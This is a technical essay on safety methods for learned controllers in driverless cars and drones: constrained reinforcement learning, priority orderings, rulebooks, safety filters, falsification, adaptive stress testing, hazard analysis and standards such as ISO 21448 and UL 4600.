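| Remaining safety budget as an input | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising penalty on the excess | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Multiplier with restricted policy updates | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Switching between reward and safety | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

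The fixed penalty did well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones, just as the cart's penalty worked on the short route but failed on the long one. The ordinary learned multiplier was the most reliable, staying within the limit in 23 of 24 cases, but it earned low rewards. The rising penalty on the excess ranked first most often but broke the limit in seven cases. The easy tasks are also a weaker test than they appear, because a program with no safety term stayed within the limit in two of them.

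The reward rankings are sensitive to learning settings. In a block-pushing task, changing one general learning setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above the previous leader. The safety results of the three multiplier methods were more stable, with costs close to the limit under most settings.

The switching method improves reward while the cost is within its limit and reduces the cost otherwise, so each kind of step can undo the other. In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) propose checking the angle between the two directions of improvement. If it is over 90 degrees, their method removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, then combines what is left. They report better results than several other methods, but CRAX does not include theirs.

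Most of these results come from programs that received exact measurements of the robot's state and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues supplied camera images instead, no method learned anything useful in five of the eight tasks. In the other three, rewards fell and the methods had more trouble staying within the limits. This is a serious gap for driving, because a car has to infer distances from its sensors.

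### Learning with a priority ordering

A limit requires the designer to know roughly what level of safety is achievable. A priority ordering doesn't, because it asks for the safest behaviour available. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a learning algorithm. The program keeps a separate estimate of future safety and future reward for every action, and chooses as follows:

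1. Find the action with the best safety estimate.
2. Keep every action whose safety estimate is within a tolerance τ of it.
3. Among those, keep the actions whose reward estimate is within τ of the best.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random.

If τ were zero, tiny errors in the safety estimates would break nearly every tie, and reward would almost never affect the choice. A large τ lets reward decide between actions that differ in safety. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct policy in small, fully explored worlds if τ is smaller than every real difference between actions, but they concede that a designer generally can't know the smallest difference in advance.

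For other tolerances, they prove that the loss of safety is at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose each collision costs 1 point, τ is 0.001 and γ is 0.99. The program can then accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of collision risk at every decision, so the guarantee allows up to 0.1 extra collisions per run, counted with discounting. A tolerance set as a percentage of the best estimate doesn't require knowing the scale of the rewards, but it is zero if a perfectly safe action has an estimate of zero.

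The trials compared three versions of the algorithm with methods that use limits. In a grid world with unsafe squares, one version was the safest but earned no reward. The other two were about as safe as most of the rivals and earned the most reward.

In a simulated junction with dense traffic, the car gained 10 points for reaching its destination and received a penalty of 1 for each collision. Under every method, the car collided about as often as one acting at random, but it got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. It seems the wrong way for a vehicle to fail, because a program that can't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones treats them as equally safe and chooses between them based on progress. A designer could add a rule that stops the car when no option is safe enough, but that would again require an absolute limit.

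Tercan and Prabhu (2024) are more critical of earlier work on priority orderings. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, they describe existing methods as rules of thumb without guarantees, and note that some could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they tested on benchmark problems.

### Rulebooks for driving

Planners can use a priority ordering without learning it by trial and error. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that the driverless car company nuTonomy used. Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly an outcome breaks that rule. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

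Measuring the degree of a violation matters when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Braking then lowers the penalty even if the car can't avoid the collision, whereas a fixed penalty per collision would be the same at any speed.

They also give an example with an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths.

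| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Longer than A |
| C | No | Yes | No | Longer than B |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. The car takes path B if staying in the lane outranks keeping a distance, and path C if the order is reversed. Path length matters only in choosing between C and D, which tie on everything else.

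The tie exists because the distance rule gives no extra credit for a gap beyond a chosen minimum. If that minimum were 1 metre and path C left 99 centimetres, path D would be chosen however long the detour. Abouelazm and colleagues recommended rulebooks partly because they need no thresholds, but individual rules can contain thresholds, which then determine when lower-ranked aims matter. Designers can also combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, which reintroduces weights within that rank.

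In one trial, Censi and colleagues gave a planner false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with limited braking and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

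Under the second ranking, the planner chose a faster impact to avoid blame. It followed both rulebooks correctly, so the trial shows that the method works as designed, but not that either ranking is right. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after public discussion.

The main weakness is that the rules are incomplete. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, while Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Their trials also consist of a few planned paths and give no collision rates, so they can't show whether a rulebook makes a car safer than a well-tuned weighted sum.

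### Correcting an action to the nearest safe one

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action before the machine carries it out. It leaves safe actions alone and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built one that needs only a few arithmetic operations. It first predicts a safety measurement one step ahead:

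predicted value = current value + g × action

A small neural network, trained on past data, supplies g, the change in the measurement per unit of action. When the action is a single number, the correction is:

λ = (predicted value − limit) / g², or zero if this is negative

corrected action = proposed action − λ × g

Suppose a cart is 9.7 metres along a corridor and must not pass the 10-metre mark. Its action is a speed that it holds for 0.2 seconds, so g is 0.2. A proposed speed of 2 m/s would take it to 10.1 metres. The formula gives λ = 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5 and a corrected speed of 2 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 1.5 m/s, which takes the cart exactly to the mark.

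A heavy cart reaching the real boundary at 1.5 m/s could not stop by the next step, so Dalal and colleagues made the filter act a small distance before it. They also assumed that only one limit matters at a time, which is reasonable in an open room with one nearest wall but less so for a car between a cyclist and a lorry.

The filter was tested in four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a target in one or three dimensions, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target in a corridor or a walled arena. For comparison, the controller was instead penalised for coming near the walls, with the penalty starting at one of six distances. At every distance, a substantial share of the runs ended in a violation, and the best distance differed between tasks with no clear pattern. With the filter, the controller never crossed a boundary in any of ten training runs per task. It also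 learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks it was the only version that learned to reach the target.

The comparison varied where the penalty began but not how large it was, so a better-chosen penalty might have done less badly. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 runs of random actions per task that trained the filter's model. In those runs, the variety of the data mattered more than the accuracy of the predictions, and more accurate predictions did not always produce a better filter, so an engineer can't judge such a filter by its prediction error alone.

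### Removing the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a filter that checks, before approving an action, whether the machine could still reach a known safe region over a sequence of future steps. In simulation it looked 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. The machine was a small drone that had to follow a figure of eight while staying inside a space slightly smaller than the figure, so following it exactly would have broken the limits.

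Some controllers were trained without the safety filter and others with it. Those trained with the filter also lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction it made. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
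| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

None of the controllers broke a limit in these tests with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, including those that had trained with it. At the two lowest correction weights, the controllers depended on the filter so much that they could barely follow the path without it. At higher weights, most of this dependence disappeared and there were fewer violations, but some still occurred. A filter therefore has to stay on, and engineers have to plan for its failure as well as the controller's.

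A controller can also repeatedly steer towards a limit while the filter repeatedly corrects it, which makes the motion jerky. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 reduced the rate of change of the drone's commands by more than half compared with training without either safety measure, but each training step took about five times as much computing time.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried Dalal and colleagues' one-step filter on the drone, but the controller failed to learn the task. They suggest the task had too many dimensions and made safety too difficult.

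The stronger filter sometimes found no action that met every limit, so the researchers allowed small breaches and reintroduced a weighted penalty for them. The filter's guarantee holds only if the errors in its model of the drone stay within a set bound. In the flights with a real drone, the largest measured error was 0.1267, but the researchers set the bound at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations, because the measurements contained a significant number of outliers. The guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors they had measured.

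### Vehicles that stop too readily

Safety measures sometimes reduce performance only slightly. In one CRAX run, a simulated robot that detoured around most hazards reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for one that drove straight through them. But the loss grows as limits tighten. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 25 to 15, reward under the learned multiplier fell much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35.

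Some controllers give up performance unnecessarily. A version of the learned multiplier that trains on stored experience finished two CRAX tasks with costs of 5.4 and 0.4, far below the limit of 25. It earned less reward than the ordinary version, which used most of the permitted cost.

Caution learned early in training can prevent a controller from learning its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to cross a small island without entering the water. After early penalties for falling in, it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A controller that also received its distance from the water learned to reach the goal. They propose adding a network that predicts how many steps away danger is and passes this prediction to the controller.

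In the same study, two established constrained methods completed only 8.8% and 7.6% of simulated drives. These figures don't show whether the methods were too cautious or drove poorly, but a car that completes so few drives is of little use even if it has few collisions.

On real roads, a needless stop can cause a crash. Suppose a filter checks for danger ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks. Each car would then stop needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make about 1,080 needless stops a day.

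A safety filter that requires more certainty before stopping causes fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards. Suppose 1% of needless hard stops cause a rear-end crash, and the designer considers such a crash a fiftieth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance that a pedestrian is there exceeds about 0.02%. Even after taking safety out of the weighted sum, the designer still has to weigh one harm against another to set the filter's trigger.

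### When the constraint itself is wrong

All these remedies assume that somebody has stated the safety requirement correctly. A requirement can be too strict, like a ban on ever crossing a line of cones, or incomplete, like the cleaning robot's limit on hiding dirt. A controller can also exploit errors in a learned safety check.

A correct requirement can also fail if the software has bad information. In Tempe, Uber's software predicted too late that the woman would be in the car's path, so a filter using the same predictions would have approved the car's speed until it was too late to avoid her. A filter that misidentifies a plastic bag as a child will stop the car unnecessarily.

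The best argument for a separate constraint is that it keeps the safety requirement apart from the weights on speed and comfort, so engineers can adjust the ride without unknowingly changing how much danger the software allows. CRAX provides some support, since changes to the learning settings altered the multiplier methods' rewards much more than their safety costs.

The separation is clearest in a filter, which engineers can read and test without the rest of the controller. Engineers can also read the priorities in a rulebook. With a multiplier, the requirement is explicit during training, but the finished policy is a neural network, and nobody can look up the limit in it. If traffic changes after training, the policy may exceed the limit even though its code hasn't changed.

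A filter with its own sensors could also catch some of the main system's perception errors, as Volvo's emergency braking might have done in Tempe. But engineers then have to decide which system should control the brakes.

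## Tests that search for the failure before release

A controller can succeed in every test run while breaking a safety constraint. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In still air it got past a single tree in all 20 test runs, but it flew closer to the tree than the rule allowed. The violation didn't affect the success rate, and the researchers found it because they tracked the drone's distance from obstacles separately.

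The simplest precaution is therefore to log each safety outcome by itself, as well as including it in the return. Engineers can then compare policies on both. In this made-up example, a taxi company tests two releases in 10,000 simulated encounters with stopped school buses each:

| Release | Average return | Illegal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 2 |
| New | 106 | 9 |

An engineer looking only at the return would choose the new release. The count of illegal passes is a reason to hold it back, but comparing rare outcomes takes a lot of testing. If the two releases were equally safe, the 11 illegal passes would split at least this unevenly about 7% of the time.

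Logging helps only if a bad result can block a release. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that their drone was safe to deploy around obstacles like those in training, in winds of up to 4.5 m/s. But the drone had broken the separation rule in still air, and it failed one run in 20 at that wind speed. They responded to the close passes by adding a penalty to the reward, but did not report how the retrained drone flew.

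### Turning a requirement into a number

Ordinary test drives rarely include the moment when two aims conflict. Falsification is an automated search for such moments, or for any other conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. Engineers first write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Remain stopped while the stop arm is out" becomes:

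always (if the stop arm is out, then speed ≤ 0.1 m/s)

The allowance of 0.1 m/s covers sensor noise. A program then calculates the requirement's robustness, a number that is positive if a run meets the requirement and negative if the run breaks it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules:

- For "speed ≤ 0.1", the robustness at each moment is 0.1 − speed.
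- For "always", it is the smallest value over the period, and for "eventually" the largest.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two values.
- For "not A", the sign reverses.

A car can break the bus requirement only while the arm is out. A car that stays still during that time scores 0.1, and one that reaches 2.5 m/s scores −2.4.

The rule for "and" avoids the main weakness of a weighted sum, because a large margin on one requirement can't make up for a violation of another. But engineers still have to rescale margins that are in different units. If one margin is in metres and the other in engine revolutions per minute, the search will concentrate on whichever usually has the smaller numbers.

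The search program picks a scenario, simulates it, calculates the robustness and uses the result to pick the next scenario, until the robustness falls below zero. In one standard benchmark, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and the search sets the throttle at seven points in time and the brake at three. The robustness was 0.42, a near miss, with full throttle at only the first three points, and −0.21, a violation, with full throttle throughout.

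The bus requirement is harder to search. The next table uses the made-up scoring rule from the discussion of the school bus recall. Under that rule, waiting is worth 4 points and moving is worth 10 times the estimated chance that the car is blocking the bus. The search varies the car's distance from the bus's path.

| Distance from the bus's path | Estimated chance of blocking | Waiting score minus moving score | Top speed with the arm out | Robustness |
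|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10% | 3 | 0 m/s | 0.1 |
| 6 m | 30% | 1 | 0 m/s | 0.1 |
| 3 m | 45% | −0.5 | 2.5 m/s | −2.4 |

The robustness is the same at 12 metres and 6 metres, so the search can't use it to detect that moving closer brings the car nearer to driving on. It can use the difference between the planner's two scores, which falls from 3 to 1. Engineers who can read these scores can guide the search with that difference and still use the speed requirement to decide whether the car passed. A policy made of a single neural network may have no such number.

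Simulations take a lot of computing time, so the usual measure of a falsification tool is how many it needs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model choose the scenarios, giving it the names of the inputs and outputs as well as the scores. It needed fewer simulations on average than established tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six, it typically found a violation on the first attempt, before it had any scores to learn from. A conventional search program can't use the meaning of a name like "throttle" to choose its first scenario.

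### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure, using a model of how probable each disturbance is. Without such a model, a search can make almost any vehicle crash in simulation by having an oncoming car swerve into it at the last moment, which gives designers little to fix.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the manoeuvres of other traffic. The learning program's reward has three parts:

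- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, minus the distance by which the vehicle missed the failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a crash needs a pedestrian to step out (1 chance in 100) and a sensor to miss them (1 in 1,000), and another needs three cars to swerve at once (1 in 1,000 each). The logarithms add up to about −11.5 for the first route and −20.7 for the second, so the program ranks the first higher.

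This reward has a main aim and a secondary one, and it can go wrong in the same way as a driving reward. Suppose an uneventful run has a log probability of −2 and misses a crash by 5 metres, so its total score is −7. Without a bonus for failure, that run scores higher than the more likely crash, which scores −11.5, and the program learns to produce ordinary traffic. A bonus of 100 raises the crash's score to 88.5, above that of the uneventful run. Lee and colleagues note that the bonus must be large enough for the program to prioritize failures.

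Researchers searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time.

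The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find, so it is not a failure rate. In random simulations of a later version, near collisions occurred in about 1.7 encounters per 10,000 on one large dataset and 3.6 per 10,000 on another.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side with the same random numbers and looks for cases where only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues used this variant to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was replacing. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and, in a second search, 39 on which only TCAS did.

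ACAS X did better than TCAS on every average measure. It reduced near collisions by between 17% and 54%, depending on the dataset, and roughly halved the number of alerts. It avoids some unnecessary alerts by alerting later, but the search showed that this can make a necessary alert come too late. In some encounters where an aircraft was climbing steeply or turning hard, TCAS warned the pilots in time and ACAS X did not. Uber's one-second delay had a similar purpose, but ACAS X was safer overall than the system it was compared with, and these encounters were very rare. The late alerts may well have been an acceptable trade-off, and the search let the designers weigh it before release.

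*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to a simulated car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing, and reports that it finds high-probability failures. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and that it keeps finding the same kinds. They added knowledge about driving to the search's reward and found a wider range of failures.

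### Collisions that different weights would avoid

When a search finds a crash, an engineer needs to know whether the objective caused it. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) gives a test that needs no expert judgement. A collision counts as avoidable if the same planner, with different settings, completes the same scenario without colliding.

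The planner came from an industrial partner and uses a weighted cost function, so the settings that change are its weights. A two-stage search first finds a collision, then looks for weights that prevent it. A combined search looks for the scenario and the new weights together. It favours scenarios that are much more dangerous with the original weights than with the new ones, and new weights that are close to the originals. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes where the two-stage search found none. The two-stage search tended to settle on collisions so severe that no weights could prevent them.

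If a small change in weights prevents a crash while the perception and the path generator stay the same, the original trade-off is a plausible cause, but not a proven one. The new weights might have made the car drive slightly slower along the whole route, so that it happened to reach the junction after the other vehicle had gone.

Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* that weights chosen to prevent one collision may not prevent others, so a later version of the search looks for weights that work in several scenarios at once. They concluded that no single set of weights is best for this planner, and rebuilt it to adjust its weights to its surroundings while driving. This may improve the driving, but it makes testing harder because engineers have to check both the rule that changes the weights and each set it can choose.

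### Setting one aim against another

The recalls and crashes described earlier suggest a more direct test. Engineers list every secondary aim and every safety constraint, then build a scenario for each pairing of an aim with a constraint, in which both apply. In each scenario, they raise the pressure from the secondary aim in steps. The car passes if this pressure never makes its behaviour less safe.

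| Secondary aim | Safety constraint | Pressure to raise | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of a bus's way | Stay stopped while the stop arm is out | Estimated chance of blocking the bus, from 0 to 100% | The car stays still |
| Arrive on time | Keep out of closed lanes | Delay behind a stopped lorry, from 10 seconds to 10 minutes | The car waits or calls for help |
| Avoid harsh braking | Brake for a person ahead | Braking needed, from 3 to 9 m/s² | The car brakes at least as hard as the need grows |
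| Clear the lane after a collision | Stay still until nobody can be underneath | Vehicles queuing behind, from 0 to 20 | The car stays still |

The test in the third row would have exposed Uber's one-second delay, which began when the car needed to brake harder than 7 m/s². Testing at 3 and 5 m/s² alone would have missed it, so the test steps have to go past every threshold in the software.

The test in the first row overwrites an estimate inside the software instead of waiting for a scenario that produces it. In the made-up example, the old predictor's estimates near a stopped bus were too low to make the car move, so replaying recorded encounters would have shown nothing wrong. Setting the estimate to 100% would have revealed the wrong priority before the predictor was replaced. Engineers can do this only if the software keeps its predictions separate from its decisions. If a single network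 does both, they have to change the scene instead, for example by adding a vehicle that waits close behind.

Some pairs have no simple right answer. For example, a car stopped for a school bus might be blocking an ambulance. The test is still useful because it forces somebody to decide what the car should do before it meets that situation.

The number of tests is manageable. Ten secondary aims and 15 constraints make 150 pairs, and testing each pair at five levels of pressure makes 750 scenarios. At a minute each, one computer could run them all in about 12.5 hours. Running every scenario under each of several further conditions, such as rain or a blocked camera, multiplies the total by the number of conditions. Engineers would then have to use a search to choose which scenarios to run.

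Engineers need to repeat the whole set of tests after a change to any module, even one with no safety role, because an update like Waymo's new predictor can trigger an existing conflict. They could also compare the old and new releases using a side-by-side search like the one for ACAS X and TCAS. This search targets situations that the update has made worse, which an improved average can hide.

This procedure comes from hindsight about a few known failures. Its value for finding unknown ones is plausible but unmeasured.

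### Finding conflicts by hazard analysis

Engineers can start drawing up the list of aims and constraints before any software exists, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using the method on real projects. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if no component breaks. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Tutorial* (Thomas, 2013) lists flawed requirements and unsafe component interactions among the causes that STPA covers.

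Stress tests of ACAS X revealed an interaction of this kind. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system instructed all three to follow the same climb rate. Every pair had exchanged messages as designed, but the aircraft kept converging without gaining vertical separation.

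An STPA team defines the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Next, it takes each control action and looks for contexts that make it unsafe. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) puts it, no control action is unsafe in itself. The team considers four ways an action can go wrong. For a driverless car and the action "move off", they might give:

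| Way the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't take it | The car stays in the path of an ambulance |
| The car takes it | The car drives past a school bus with its stop arm out |
| Wrong time or order | The car moves as the arm folds, before the last child reaches the kerb |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The car starts to clear the way and halts where children are crossing |

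The first two rows show why STPA is useful for conflicts between aims. STPA makes the team consider both taking an action and not taking it, so the team finds that moving and waiting can each be dangerous and that the design needs a rule for choosing between them.

The team then works out what could cause each unsafe action. A car might pass the school bus because the software wrongly predicts that the car is in the way, or because the prediction is right but the software gives clearing the way too much priority. Better prediction would not fix the second problem, so the team requires the car to stay still while the arm is out, whether or not it is blocking the bus. Engineers can write that requirement in temporal logic and give it to a falsification tool.

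A learned controller is harder to analyse because its decisions are spread through a neural network. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divided the drone's mission into phases, such as take-off, avoiding obstacles and landing, and looked for unsafe actions by testing each phase under worsening conditions. With a group of three trees in still air, the success rate fell to 90%. With one tree and a wind of 9 m/s, it fell to 55%, mostly because the drone steered away too weakly or too strongly. They acknowledge that the method depends heavily on expert judgement and isn't guaranteed to find every hazard.

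### What the safety standards cover

Two standards for automated vehicles are relevant to conflicting aims, although neither prescribes how to rank them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, gives guidance on risks that arise when a system's design is inadequate for its task, whether through "insufficiencies of specification" or poor performance. A car that passes a school bus because its software ranks two aims wrongly therefore falls within the standard's scope, even if every sensor and computer works perfectly.

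The standard gives less help with writing the objective. Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262, an older standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety in a way that designers could build into a reward function, which they consider essential. ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448 and began work on the working draft on 3 July 2026. ISO's entry for the new edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, keeps the wording about insufficient specifications.

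UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. The standard requires no particular technology or design approach, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, so a developer could meet it with a weighted sum, a rulebook or a safety filter. An independent assessor has to audit the safety case for completeness, but the assessor may work for the developer, and the developer doesn't have to publish the case.

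Software with conflicting aims could pass a safety assessment under UL 4600 because of how the standard treats risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that acceptability depends on the vehicle's overall risk, that the standard highly recommends adding up the individual risks, and that whoever writes the safety case has latitude to define "safe". Suppose an update prevents ten rear-end crashes a year and causes one collision at a school bus, which the developer rates as five times as bad. Total risk falls by five units, so the update looks like an improvement, because the safety argument now uses a weighted sum as the software did. A developer could also use the latitude in defining "safe" to set a separate limit for school buses, and the standard's long lists of topics to consider may prompt one to do so.

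UL 4600 is more demanding after release. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that it requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds, and action when they show that it doesn't. For the school bus conflict, a suitable indicator would be how many times per 1,000 encounters a car moves while the bus's arm is out. The total crash rate would be a poor indicator because a car can break the rule many times before it hits anyone. Ratiu and colleagues find that the reasons an indicator contributes to safety often go unstated, and they suggest monitoring the indicators themselves.

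The third and most recent edition of the standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless lorries to its scope. It predates all of Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls.

### What a clean result means

A search finds violations only of the requirements it is given. In the speed benchmark, the run that scored 0.42 passed because the car stayed below 120 for 20 seconds, but it exceeded 120 shortly afterwards. The test would not have detected this even if the designers had cared about the car's speed after 20 seconds. Similarly, a requirement to stop for school buses doesn't rule out stopping and then moving off too early.

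Simulators also leave things out. The ACAS X simulations used noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. They also omitted the early traffic warnings that pilots receive in real aircraft, which probably made some failures look more likely than they are. In tests for conflicts between aims, the most serious omission would be prediction error. If a simulator gave the planner the true intentions of other road users, a wrong prediction could never trigger the courtesy feature, and the school bus failure could not appear.

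If a search finds no failure, either none exists or the search missed it, and Lee and colleagues say their method can't distinguish between these cases. Formal verification, which checks every possibility or constructs a proof, can show that a model contains no violation. But it scales poorly to large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of it.

Random testing gives a weaker but measurable assurance. If the chance of failure per test is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

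p = 3 / n

Under the rule of three, an engineer who runs n tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 / n. The drone's 20 successes in still air therefore rule out only failure rates above about 15%. After 3,000 simulated school bus encounters without an illegal pass, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and a fleet that met 5,000 stopped buses a week could illegally pass five. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million encounters without an illegal pass.

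The same arithmetic applies to road testing. Cruise's cars would have had to drive about 30 million miles without a collision like the one in San Francisco to show with 95% confidence that such collisions happen less than once in 10 million miles. That is roughly six times the distance they had driven.

The rule applies only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet. Ten thousand simulations from a falsification tool don't qualify, because the tool chose each one based on the others. Three thousand encounters recorded in one city don't qualify either if the cars will also drive in another city where buses stop on wider roads. After a software update, the earlier clean tests describe a system that no longer exists. An engineer can still rely on them only by arguing that the change can't affect the behaviour they tested, and the new predictor in Waymo's cars shows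 how easily that argument can be wrong.
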